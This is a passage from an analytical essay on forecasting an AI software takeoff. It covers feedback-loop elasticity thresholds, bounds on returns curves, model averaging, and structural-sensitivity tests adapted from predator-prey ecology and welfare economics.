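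If the fast tasks account for only 10% of costs, growth starts at just under 5% a year and falls to 2.5% within ten years. Even an unlimited supply of the fast tasks would then raise total output by only 18%.

The dispute is therefore largely about what share of the economy's tasks machines can quickly get better at, and how soon the slower tasks will start improving quickly too. GATE assumes that enough compute automates every task. Weak-link modellers calibrate their equations to the history of automation, which is better evidence than an assumed rule. But machines have historically taken over only some tasks at a time, so that history may be a poor guide to AI that can learn most of the remaining ones. Weak-link models also use a CES formula, so like GATE they assume a constant elasticity of substitution.

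Bottlenecks in the wider economy need not slow AI research. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour without additional physical capital would raise world output about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. A bottleneck in construction or health care could keep economic growth modest while AI abilities improved very quickly. A bottleneck would slow a software explosion only if it were in AI research itself, and the obvious candidate is compute for experiments.

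The table compares these models with the AI Futures Model, which relates time horizons to effective compute.

| Model | What modellers vary | What they hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Training requirements, the 20–100% gap, research returns, bottlenecks, investment growth | CES production, hardware × software, the rule for task requirements, no deployment delay |
| GATE | Substitution between tasks, research returns, adjustment costs, three optional frictions | List of tasks, automation rule, effective compute as a single number |
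| Davidson and Houlden | Initial speed-up, starting r, distance to the ceiling | Equal fall in r with each doubling |
| Li and colleagues | Size and timing of improvements, r, delay | Power law for research |
| AI Futures Model | Growth of time horizons, effect of AI on research | Constant-factor change in the compute needed for each doubling, S-curve for coding automation |
| Weak-link growth models | Productivity of machines and people in each task | CES production with σ below 1 |

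## Forecasting without a fixed formula

A forecaster who doesn't trust any formula for the returns curve can still estimate something narrower than the full path of AI progress. One way is to measure how strong the feedback loop is now, without predicting its later strength. The other is to assume only a general property of the curve, such as that it always rises, and calculate the fastest and slowest takeoff that property allows.

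### Adding up the feedback paths

Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop's present strength. They draw AI research as a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the ones that depend on it, and each arrow has an elasticity. Algorithmic efficiency, A, affects the speed of its own improvement along two paths. On the direct path, past discoveries make new ones harder or easier to find. The indirect path runs through capability, as better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does better research.

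The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strength of the whole loop is the sum over all paths:

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research speed)

This total is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. If it is above 1, the percentage growth rate of A keeps increasing even with no added staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The total is 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2, so the growth rate keeps rising. If a shortage of experiment compute lowers the 0.5% to 0.3%, the total falls to 0.8 and the growth rate declines.

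In the power-law model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the path through AI labour adds λ, so the total is the growth exponent p. But p is the same at every level of software, whereas Cunningham and colleagues let each elasticity change as AI improves. They also don't assume a formula for how human researchers, AI and experiment compute combine, arguing that nobody understands that relationship well and that the condition depends only on its current slope.

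When several quantities accumulate at once, adding up paths is not enough. Davidson and colleagues derived the general condition, which uses a table of how strongly each quantity speeds up every other. Suppose that training efficiency and the efficiency of running models each have a total elasticity of 0.8 on their own, and that a 1% gain in either also speeds up progress in the other by 0.3%. If both rise by 1%, both speeds rise by 1.1%, so the pair accelerates although neither would alone. Revenue can create similar feedback if more capable AI earns money that buys more chips.

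### Where the 15% threshold comes from

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research, which other papers call r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and effort triple every year, so the return is 1. For the last factor, they use the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against training compute. A model trained with twice the compute scores about 4.5 points higher, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

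So each doubling of research effort eventually doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort again, so effort must grow about 15% per point.

The estimate of 9% comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a doubling every 8 points instead of every 4.5, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

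METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. For example, the paper's survey of the evidence includes an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting everything from data to post-training. If research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and productivity needs to double only every 9.4 points. The engineers' reports would then put the loop above the threshold.

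Other corrections have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In addition, the slope of 4.5 points per doubling comes from differences in compute, not in algorithms. If many new algorithms help only in very large training runs, a lab with fixed compute would get fewer points from them.

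### Naam's lower estimate

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. If he is right, productivity now doubles only every 22 to 45 points on the scale above.

One adjustment removes most of the gap between the two estimates. Cunningham and colleagues concede that a gain in each researcher's productivity overstates the gain in research, because labour is only one of the inputs. If labour has a weight of one third, roughly its share of costs, and the inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, a fourfold gain per researcher makes research only 1.6 times as productive. At that rate, research productivity doubles every 24 points, about five times too slowly. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. With a twofold gain, the loop is more than ten times too weak.

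In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls the five-to-tenfold figure tentative and compares it with data from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while each researcher ran only 60% more experiments. On those figures, 1% more tokens goes with about 0.1% more experiments. However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of research, since agents may also improve how experiments are designed. Researchers may also waste tokens as tokens become cheap.

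Newer reports suggest a stronger loop. According to The Indian Express, METR polled and interviewed Anthropic staff, and those with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The doubling is real even if staff exaggerate, provided they exaggerate by the same factor each time. By the paper's calibration, the loop would have passed the threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above the older one, or less than 1.5 points if labour has a weight of one third.

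I would put little weight on any one of these ratios. They range from a tenth of the threshold to above it, and much of that range comes from the choice of what counts as research effort.

### An estimate that hardly depends on the formula

Another METR calculation shows why a present measurement can do without a precise formula. Anthropic's contributors were producing about eight times as much code as before, and METR (2026) asked how much more productive this made them overall. The answer should depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of their work. If U is the overall gain, g is the speed-up on coding and b is the share of time that coding used to take, the CES formula gives

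U = [b × g^(σ−1) + 1 − b]^(1/(σ−1))

and code output rises by a factor of g^σ / U^(σ−1).

If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, U is 2.7 when σ is 0.5, 2.8 when σ is 1 and 2.9 when σ is 2. A higher σ makes any given speed-up on coding more valuable, but it also means a smaller speed-up can explain the extra code. When σ is near 1, these effects cancel if output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to eight.

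The estimates diverge as the change gets larger. If code output had risen 50-fold, the same three values of σ would give overall gains of 3.7, 7.1 and 13.5. Knowing the gain at eightfold output would barely help to predict which of these would follow.

### What the present strength leaves open

A total elasticity above 1 today means that progress is accelerating today. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change, and they describe *growth spurts*, in which total elasticity stays above 1 for a while and then falls below it. Suppose training involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If the two cost the same at the start, cutting the cost of that one to zero would only double overall efficiency. At first, a 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After a ninefold improvement, another 1% raises it by only 0.1%.

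In one experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from spending on human labour. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is better evidence that returns can collapse than that they usually do.

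The elasticities could also rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recounts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics because computers can check answers in both fields, and that in mathematics AI went from failing at sums to solving famous problems within a few years. If so, the feedback loop, which is weak today, could be much stronger within a few models.

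Naam expects the opposite, arguing that experiments with teams of agents show logarithmic or worse returns. If research output rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, its elasticity shrinks towards zero as the number grows, and the loop dies out. Naam's charts extend such curves to a billion agents, far beyond any experiment. The logarithm may be right, but a forecaster who uses it is again choosing a functional form.

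### The fastest and slowest curves of a given shape

Without a formula, a forecaster can still bound the time that later stages take by considering every *admissible* curve, meaning every one that meets some stated conditions. The time from one level of software to another is the integral of 1/f(A), where f(A) is the rate of improvement at level A. Ord also uses this integral to test for singular growth. A curve that is higher everywhere reaches the target sooner, so the highest admissible curve gives the shortest time and the lowest gives the longest.

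The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose researchers know that progress has a speed of 1 with today's software (A = 1) and 24.5 with software ten times better (A = 10), and that the elasticity is 1.39 at both points. The power curve A^1.39 fits all of this, but so do many other curves. As before, one unit of time is about six and a half months.

If f always rises, the speed between A = 1 and A = 10 stays between 1 and 24.5. The slowest curve stays at 1 until just before A = 10 and takes 9 / 1 = 9 units of time. The fastest jumps to 24.5 at once and takes 9 / 24.5 = 0.37 units. The power curve takes 1.52 units.

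Convexity narrows this range considerably. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points. That line has a slope of 23.5 / 9 = 2.62, and software that follows it reaches A = 10 in

ln(24.5) / 2.62 = 1.22 units.

A convex curve also never falls below its tangents. The tangent at A = 1 has a slope of 1.39, and the one at A = 10 has a slope of 1.39 × 24.5 / 10 = 3.41. They cross at A = 4.54, where the speed is 5.92. The slowest convex curve follows the first tangent up to that point and then the second:

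ln(5.92) / 1.39 + ln(24.5 / 5.92) / 3.41 = 1.70 units.

The measured slopes matter as much as the convexity. Without them, a convex curve could stay close to 1 over most of the interval, and the upper limit would still be 9 units.

Above A = 10 there are no data, and one side of each range opens up.

| Assumption about f | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 1,000 | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.37 to 9 units (2.4 to 58 months) | 0 to 40 units (0 to 22 years) | Undecided |
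| Rising and convex | 1.22 to 1.70 units (7.9 to 11.0 months) | 0 to 1.45 units (0 to 9.4 months) | Undecided |
| Rising, and concave above 10 | – | 1.45 to 40 units (9.4 months to 22 years) | No |
| Elasticity never rises but stays at 1 or more | 1.52 units (9.9 months) | 0.87 to 1.88 units (5.7 to 12.2 months) | Undecided |
| Power curve | 1.52 units (9.9 months) | 0.87 units (5.7 months) | Yes |

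A curve that only has to never fall may rise steeply right after A = 10 or stay at 24.5 until A = 1,000. A convex curve may also rise steeply, but it can't fall below its tangent at A = 10, so A takes at most 1.45 units of time to go from 10 to 1,000.

Concave curves, which bend downwards, stay below that same tangent. Researchers who knew only which way the curve bends above A = 10 could therefore tell whether the next hundredfold gain takes more or less than 9.4 months. The measurements already rule out a concave curve between A = 1 and A = 10, because it would have to stay below its tangent at A = 1, and that tangent reaches a speed of only 13.5 at A = 10, compared with the measured 24.5.

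If the curve is concave, software also cannot reach infinity at a finite date. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, and software that follows a straight line grows exponentially at most. A convex curve may or may not produce such a singularity. For example, the earlier curve A log A is convex, but software that follows it stays finite at every date.

More data would narrow the forecast mainly within the measured range. If researchers knew the speed at a 3.2-fold gain, halfway to 10 on a log scale, and it matched the power curve's, rising curves would take between 0.71 and 3.54 units to reach A = 10, instead of between 0.37 and 9. The range of times from A = 10 to A = 1,000 would stay the same.

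### Which shapes a forecaster may assume

Each of these assumptions affects the results. If software has a ceiling, progress slows to zero near it and f does not always rise. Without the assumption that f always rises, the 22-year limit disappears and the time from 10 to 1,000 could be infinite. Davidson and Houlden's model, in which returns worsen until software reaches a ceiling, would be inadmissible in every row of the table.

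The dispute is largely about whether the returns curve is convex. If the supply of experiment compute is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between compute and AI labour is below 1, compute limits what AI labour can add, and with the usual values of β the curve becomes concave at high levels of software. Assuming convexity above A = 10 therefore means assuming that compute does not become a bottleneck, while assuming concavity rules out a singularity from the start.

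The convexity assumption also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Researchers often use an index that rises by the same amount each time A doubles. If the index, rather than A, improves at a speed that is a convex function of its own level, the same data imply that growth from A = 10 to 1,000 takes at most 7.0 months instead of 9.4. The slowest curve on this scale is a version of the earlier logarithmic curve, A(1 + c ln A).

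Elasticity may be easier to argue about than convexity because researchers already estimate it. Someone who thinks that returns will worsen with scale, but that the elasticity will never fall below 1, gets a range of 5.7 to 12.2 months, which is narrow enough to be useful. The power curve is the fastest curve possible under this assumption, rather than a middle case.

### The same problem in economics

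Economists face a similar integral when they estimate how much a tax or tariff costs consumers. They need the area beside the demand curve between the old and new prices, but often have data only at those two prices. Kang and Vasserman (2022), in *Robust Bounds for Welfare Analysis*, note that economists usually assume a convenient formula for the curve, and that conservative bounds derived without a formula are often extreme. The range of 0.37 to 9 units above is an example.

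Kang and Vasserman's solution is to calculate bounds for families of demand curves that economists already consider plausible. They show that linear, exponential and constant-elasticity demand are extreme cases in different families. An economist who picks one of these for convenience therefore gets the highest or lowest estimate in some family, perhaps without meaning to. The same is true in the takeoff example, where the straight line is an extreme case among convex curves and the power curve is an extreme case among curves whose elasticity never rises.

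In *shape-restricted estimation*, economists assume that a function has properties such as "always rising" or "concave", instead of assuming a formula for it. Rosa Matzkin's work from 1991 onwards laid much of the foundation by showing how to estimate people's preferences from their choices when the preferences are known only to be monotone and concave. In *partial identification*, which Charles Manski did most to establish, researchers report the whole range of answers that the data and credible assumptions allow, instead of a single estimate.

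An estimate that gives only a range can still overturn a conventional assumption. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) studies how much weight farmers in an Iowa county give to next year's income compared with this year's. Most studies of this type set the weight between 0.9 and 0.99 instead of estimating it. For farmers who sometimes plant corn two years in a row, the paper assumes only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. The weight must then lie between 0.681 and 0.848, which excludes all the usual values. Takeoff models could benefit from a similar result. However, economic theory can justify the assumption about crop payoffs, and no comparable theory establishes whether returns to AI research are increasing or diminishing.

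Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warns against re-estimating a model at two or three nearby values of an assumed number and treating the results as the range of possible answers, as economists often do. Checking the end points is enough only if the answer moves in one direction as the number rises. The time to reach a target does this in the simple equation dA/dt = f(A), because a higher f always means faster growth. Larger takeoff models may not have this property. In the Full Takeoff Model, for example, making the hardest tasks harder brings forward the date when investors "wake up".

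It is often more practical to ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse a conclusion. Lau calls the value at which this happens the *breakdown point* and cites a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Manski, among others, for the idea. *Robustness Measures for Welfare Analysis* (Kang and Vasserman, 2025) applies the idea to whole curves by calculating how far the gradient and curvature of the true demand curve would have to depart from the assumed form to overturn a result.

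On the power curve, going from A = 10 to 1,000 takes 5.7 months. If the elasticity changes to some other constant above A = 10, the step still takes less than a year unless that constant is about 1.01 or lower, and less than two years unless it is about 0.73 or lower. A reader who finds 0.73 implausible can therefore accept the two-year limit without choosing a curve. Someone who expects severe compute bottlenecks could dispute that limit by arguing that the elasticity does fall that low.

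### Cheaper ways to loosen the formula

Bounds give no probabilities and are hard to compute for a model with dozens of equations. A modeller can instead add one parameter that lets the curve bend. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, fitted a concave curve to time horizons.

In the power-law model, the extra parameter could be how much the elasticity changes with each tenfold increase in A. Suppose the elasticity starts at 1.39.

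| Change in elasticity per tenfold gain | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.1 | 9.6 months | 13.6 months | Yes |
| None | 9.9 months | 15.5 months | Yes |
| Falls by 0.1 | 10.2 months | 18.6 months | No |

Adding a parameter for a steady change in elasticity takes almost no extra work and covers much of the uncertainty about a thousandfold gain. The parameter is very hard to estimate from data on the first tenfold gain, since the three waiting times differ by about nine days at each step, so the modeller has to choose its range by judgement. It also fixes what happens in the distant future. Any steady rise in elasticity makes growth singular, while any steady fall, however slow, eventually takes the elasticity below 1 and then below zero, after which better AI slows progress. A modeller who wants to leave open whether a singularity occurs needs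 a different kind of curve.

Forecasters can also run the model with a few formulas and give each a probability. *AI 2027* did this with its exponential and accelerating curves. Statisticians call this *model averaging* and usually revise the probabilities according to how well each formula fits the data.

Takeoff data barely change the probabilities a modeller assigns to different curves. For example, the power curve and the logarithmic curve from earlier agree on today's speed and elasticity, and after the first doubling their speeds differ by 3%. If each curve started with a probability of 50%, and researchers then measured the speed with a typical error of 20% and got a result that matched the power curve exactly, that curve's probability would rise to only 50.3%. The forecast probability of a singularity is therefore almost the same as the one the modeller assumed at the start.

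An average can also mislead if the modeller averages the wrong quantity. The two curves take 15.5 and 21.8 months to reach a thousandfold gain, and the average of 18.7 months is a sensible summary. But at 16.7 months, software is infinitely good on the power curve and 82 times better than at the start on the other. The average level is therefore infinite, and would be even if the power curve had a probability of one in a million. Medians avoid this problem, as does the probability of reaching a finite level by a given date.

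The most flexible method is to draw the curve at random. The modeller might let the elasticity take a small random step with each small percentage gain in A. Each draw then has its own bends and flat stretches, and together the draws give a probability of reaching any finite target. This represents uncertainty better than a single curvature parameter does, because uncertainty widens as software improves beyond the range of the data and no draw has to follow a simple formula.

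The settings decide whether growth can be singular. If the steps are independent and the elasticity has no tendency to return to a central value, it will eventually spend such long stretches below 1 that the total waiting time is infinite, so the probability of a singularity is zero. If the elasticity always tends to return to 1.39, the probability is one. The two versions can look almost identical over the first few tenfold gains, so the modeller could not use early data to choose between them.

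For finite targets, random curves are probably the best of the three methods if a modeller has the resources to use them, and a curvature parameter is a reasonable substitute over two or three tenfold gains. Either method is more convincing when its results are reported alongside the bounds. If random curves give 5 to 8 months for the step from A = 10 to 1,000, while rising curves in general allow anything up to 22 years, the narrow range comes almost entirely from how the modeller drew the curves.

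## A test from ecology for nearly identical curves

A modeller who has drawn many possible curves still needs to know how often two reasonable ones lead to opposite conclusions. Ecologists have a score for this. In 1999, Wood and Thomas showed in *Super-sensitivity to structure in biological models* that apparently tiny changes to a model's equations could alter its predictions alarmingly, a problem ecologists now call *structural sensitivity*.

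### Three feeding curves for one predator

The best-known case is a model with x as the density of prey and y as the density of predators:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − f(x)y

dy/dt = f(x)y − my

Without predators, the prey multiply at a rate that starts at r and falls to zero as they approach K, the largest population their food can support. Each predator eats f(x) prey per unit of time, where x is the density of prey. The feeding curve f rises with x and then levels off, because a predator can handle or digest only so much. Predators die at rate m. The two populations either settle at an equilibrium or keep oscillating.

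*Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure* (Fussmann and Blasius, 2005) compares three formulas for f. Holling's formula assumes that predators divide their time between searching for prey and handling it, and Ivlev's assumes that digestion limits how much they eat. The hyperbolic tangent has no biological basis, but some modellers use it. With suitable parameters, the three curves look almost the same.

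In all three versions, a richer food supply for the prey (a higher K) eventually turns a stable equilibrium into oscillations. Wyse, Martignoni and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models* that, with r = 1 and m = 0.1, the value of K at which this happens differs more than twentyfold across the versions.

| Formula for f(x) | Prey density at equilibrium | Elasticity of f there | Equilibrium stable up to |
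|---|---|---|---|
| Holling: 3.05x / (1 + 2.68x) | 0.036 | 0.91 | K = 0.445 |
| Ivlev: 1 − e^(−2x) | 0.053 | 0.95 | K = 1.07 |
| Hyperbolic tangent: 0.99 tanh(1.48x) | 0.068 | 0.99 | K = 10.1 |

At K = 2, the populations settle down under the hyperbolic tangent formula but oscillate under the other two. At K = 5, the hyperbolic tangent can produce either outcome, depending on the starting populations. Under Holling's formula, the oscillations at high K bring both species close to extinction.

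The formulas disagree because stability depends on the slope of the curve as well as its height. *How far details are important in ecosystem modelling* makes the same point about plankton models, where curves of similar shape gave similar equilibria with different stability. In the predator model, if e is the elasticity of f at the equilibrium prey density x*, the equilibrium is stable as long as

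K < x*(2 − e) / (1 − e).

The limit on K grows without bound as e approaches 1. The value of 1 − e falls from 0.052 with Ivlev's formula to 0.007 with the hyperbolic tangent, which accounts for most of the nearly tenfold rise in the limit. The rest comes from the higher prey density at equilibrium.

The curves are less alike than they look, however. Fussmann and Blasius matched them over prey densities from 0 to 4, but every equilibrium lies below 0.07. At a density of 0.05, a predator eats 1.8 times as much under Holling's formula as under the hyperbolic tangent. Much of the disagreement came from matching the curves over too wide a range. When Wyse and colleagues instead fitted the other two formulas to Holling's between 0 and 0.1, the limits on K became 0.445, 0.463 and 0.773.

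Random shocks can also hide the effect of the choice of formula. In *No sensitivity to functional forms in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model*, Barraquand (2022) added strong environmental noise to the growth of both populations, and the three formulas then produced very similar fluctuations. The noise kept restarting oscillations that would otherwise have died away. Randomness helps takeoff modellers less, because Li and colleagues proved that random timing does not move the threshold for singular growth.

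### Testing every curve close to the data

Comparing three formulas says little about all the others that would fit. Adamson and Morozov (2020), in *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*, describe a test for whole sets of curves that they had developed over the previous decade. With one uncertain curve, it works as follows:

1. Fit a base curve to the data, using any convenient formula.
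2. Admit every curve that stays within a distance ε of the base curve, has the right general shape and does not bend too sharply. A feeding curve, for example, must start at zero, rise and bend downwards.
3. Identify the few local quantities that determine whether the equilibrium is stable. In the predator model above, these are the prey density at equilibrium and the slope of f there.
4. Find every combination of these quantities that at least one admissible curve can produce.
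5. Calculate which combinations give a stable equilibrium, and let s be their share of the total.

The *degree of structural sensitivity* is then

Δ = 4s(1 − s).

Δ is 0 if all the combinations agree, 0.36 if 90% of them agree, and 1 if they split evenly. Half of Δ is the probability that two combinations drawn at random give opposite answers. The usual calculation treats all combinations as equally likely, though other weightings are possible.

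Without the limit on bending, a curve could stay arbitrarily close to the base curve and still have tiny, steep wiggles, so its slope at the equilibrium could be anything.

Reducing the problem to local quantities makes an infinite set of curves manageable. To test whether a feeding curve can have a given slope at a given equilibrium, the modeller draws the highest and lowest curves that could pass through that point with that slope. The highest is the tangent, because the curve bends downwards, and the lowest is a parabola that bends as sharply as the limit allows. An admissible curve exists if the tangent stays above the bottom of the error band, the parabola stays below the top, and a similar check is met at zero prey.

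The test can find disagreement that varying the parameters would miss. An earlier application used a model of algae and the tiny animals that eat them. At one setting, every admissible version of the usual formula for the algae's nutrient uptake gave an unstable equilibrium, while other curves just as close to the base curve gave a stable one.

The result depends on ε. *Modeling Cost-Associated Cooperation* (2025) applies the test to another model of interacting species and reports that raising ε from 0.05 to 0.1 made the model sensitive from the start of the range studied. A degree of sensitivity therefore means little unless the modeller also reports ε and can justify it from the data.

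### Finding the curve responsible

Most models contain several uncertain curves, and Δ alone does not show which one matters most. The 2020 paper adds two measures for this. The first is how quickly Δ falls as the error in each curve shrinks. The second is the *partial degree of sensitivity*, which the modeller calculates by varying one curve while holding the others fixed, working out Δ, and averaging the result over the possible versions of the fixed curves.

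Adamson and Morozov tried these measures on a food chain with a resource, a consumer that eats it and a top predator that eats the consumer. They treated the curves for the resource's growth rate and the top predator's feeding rate as uncertain. Δ was 0.51 at the start, which means about 15% of the combinations disagreed with the rest. The partial degree was 0.33 for the feeding curve and 0.21 for the growth curve, so better data on feeding would likely help more.

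They then supposed that new experiments reduced the error in the feeding curve by 25% and the error in the growth curve by about 17%, which lowered total error by about 21%. Δ fell by more than half, to 0.24. The growth curve now mattered slightly more than the feeding curve, with partial degrees of 0.15 and 0.12. A second round of experiments cut the remaining error by about another 21%, but lowered Δ only to 0.21.

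This example illustrates how the method works better than it shows how much the method would help in practice. Adamson and Morozov made up the data, including the true curves. They also switched to new base curves after each round, so the smaller errors may account for only part of the fall in Δ. Even so, the change in ranking shows that the curve most worth studying may change after the next experiment.

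### Applying the test to a returns curve

The published analyses of the takeoff models compared earlier do not include a test of this kind. The simplest starting point would be to test whether progress is accelerating now in the single equation dA/dt = f(A). This depends only on whether the elasticity of f at today's level of A is above 1. That elasticity is a local quantity, like those that determine stability in the predator model.

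Suppose researchers have data covering the last tenfold gain in software, and a power curve with an elasticity of 1.2 fits the data. Suppose also that the true speed of progress was within about 20% of that curve throughout, and that the elasticity changes by at most 0.5 per tenfold gain. These numbers are illustrative.

The local quantities are today's speed and today's elasticity. For the elasticity to be well below 1.2 today, progress must have been faster than the base curve a little earlier, and the error band limits how much faster. The largest possible departure from 1.2 is

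2√(bε) = 2√(0.217 × 0.2) = 0.42,

where ε is the error in the natural logarithm of the speed and b is the most that the elasticity can change per unit of ln A. Today's elasticity could therefore be anywhere from 0.78 to 1.62. About 17% of the admissible combinations put it below 1, which gives a Δ of 0.56.

Every power curve that stays within the same error band over the whole tenfold range has an elasticity between 1.03 and 1.37, so progress accelerates in all of them. A modeller who varied only the parameters of the power law would therefore find no disagreement about whether progress accelerates.

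| Elasticity of base curve | Error in speed | Largest change in elasticity per tenfold gain | Share with growth slowing | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| 1.39 | 20% | 1.0 | 8% | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.5 | 17% | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 10% | 0.5 | 7% | 0.26 |

Better measurements help a lot in this example, as they did in the food chain. But the limit on how fast the elasticity can change matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. The real data on speed are also much worse than the data in the example. Without a good yearly series for software progress, a modeller can't fit a base curve properly or justify a value of ε.

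Even perfect data on A may not reveal how much AI contributes to progress. In *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) ask when perfect observations are enough to recover an unknown curve, f. They are enough if researchers can observe A directly and f is the whole right-hand side of the equation, but not if f is added to another term with an unknown parameter, because f can absorb any change in that parameter. Suppose human researchers contribute hA to progress, with h unknown, and AI contributes f(A). A record of A could then reveal the total at the levels software has reached, but not AI's part of it. Modellers should therefore apply the test to the total, or measure AI's contribution separately.

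### Targets, dates and explosions

Takeoff forecasts mostly concern how long progress will take, which depends on more than local quantities. Adamson and Morozov expect their method to be particularly hard to apply to such outputs, since the modeller may have to consider the entire curve. The calculation is still manageable with one equation. If today's elasticity is 1.39 and today's growth rate is 0.154 a month, both known exactly, and the elasticity again changes by at most 0.5 per tenfold gain, every admissible curve reaches a thousandfold gain in between 10 months and a little over eight years.

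The modeller can ask whether software will reach that level by a given date. If the date is nine months or nine years away, all the curves give the same answer, so Δ is zero however the modeller weights them. For dates in between, Δ depends on the weights. A shortcut is to assume that the elasticity changes steadily and that every rate of change from −0.5 to +0.5 per tenfold gain is equally likely.

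| Thousandfold gain within | Share of curves that reach it | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0% | 0 |
| 1 year | 28% | 0.80 |
| 2 years | 70% | 0.84 |
| 5 years | 92% | 0.30 |
| 9 years | 100% | 0 |

On these assumptions, a forecast for one or two years from now depends heavily on the shape of the curve, but a forecast for nine years from now does not. Reporting this difference is more useful than giving one score for the whole model.

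The test is badly suited to determining whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date, because that depends on the curve far above any data. If the error band follows the base curve all the way up, every admissible curve gives the same answer as the base curve. Growth becomes infinite at a finite date under all of them if the base is A^1.39, and under none of them if it is the logarithmic curve A(1 + 0.39 ln A). Δ is zero in both cases, although the answers are opposite. If the band instead stops at today's level, curves of both kinds are always admissible, and the weights alone determine Δ.

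Ecologists can reduce structural sensitivity by collecting more data near the equilibrium, as Wyse and colleagues recommend. Takeoff modellers cannot collect data near a distant target, so they can only choose nearer targets or repeat the test as software improves.

Models with many equations would need sampling. The modeller would draw a version of each uncertain curve, run the model, record whether it reached the target by the chosen date, and repeat this many times. Partial degrees could then show whether the result depends more on, say, the returns to software research or the rule that links compute to the share of tasks AI can do. That rule is worth testing because one critic's change to it lengthened takeoff by more than two years in the Full Takeoff Model. The ecological test takes less computation because checking local stability requires no simulation. But Davidson has already run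 the Full Takeoff Model on thousands of random draws of its inputs, so drawing the curves as well should be feasible.

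## Why a test over many curves can still mislead

Testing many returns curves avoids relying on a single formula, but the modeller must still choose which scale to measure capability on, which curves to include and how much weight to give each. Any of these choices can determine the result, and more data may not correct a bad choice.

### Relabelling capability

Suppose an AI's capability A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Ord uses this pattern as an example of growth that outpaces every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. If it continues, the logarithm of A rises with the square of time, and A grows at a speed proportional to A√(log A), a returns curve that is convex once A passes about 1.65. If researchers instead measure the same systems on the same dates by B = log A, then B grows at a speed proportional to √B, which is concave.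 A test that admits only convex curves would therefore include this history when capability is measured by A but exclude it when capability is measured by B.

Chess ratings raise the same problem. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as an opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo but by 33% a year in strength. Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description.

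Measurement theory classifies scales by the relabellings they allow. A bare ranking of AI systems is an ordinal scale, which allows any relabelling that keeps the order, so it can't show whether a returns curve is convex. An interval scale can, because only its zero and unit are arbitrary. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a capability score estimated statistically from test answers. An elasticity also needs a true zero. If researchers add 1 to every value of A, the elasticity at A = 1 doubles, so 1.39 becomes 2.78 and 0.8 becomes 1.6. The second change alters the conclusion about whether growth is accelerating.

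Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without bound whenever the other does. A and log A are similar, so if A becomes infinite on a given date, log A becomes infinite on the same date.

| Returns curve for A | Speed of B = log A | Growth of A | Growth of B | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Exponential | Linear | No |
| A√(log A) | √B | Faster than exponential | Quadratic | No |
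| A log A | B | Faster than exponential | Exponential | No |
| A(log A)² | B² | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at a finite date | Yes |
| A^1.39 | e^(0.39B) | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at a finite date | Yes |

The threshold for singular growth lies between the third and fourth rows on both scales. The threshold for faster-than-exponential growth lies just below the first row for A but below the third for B.

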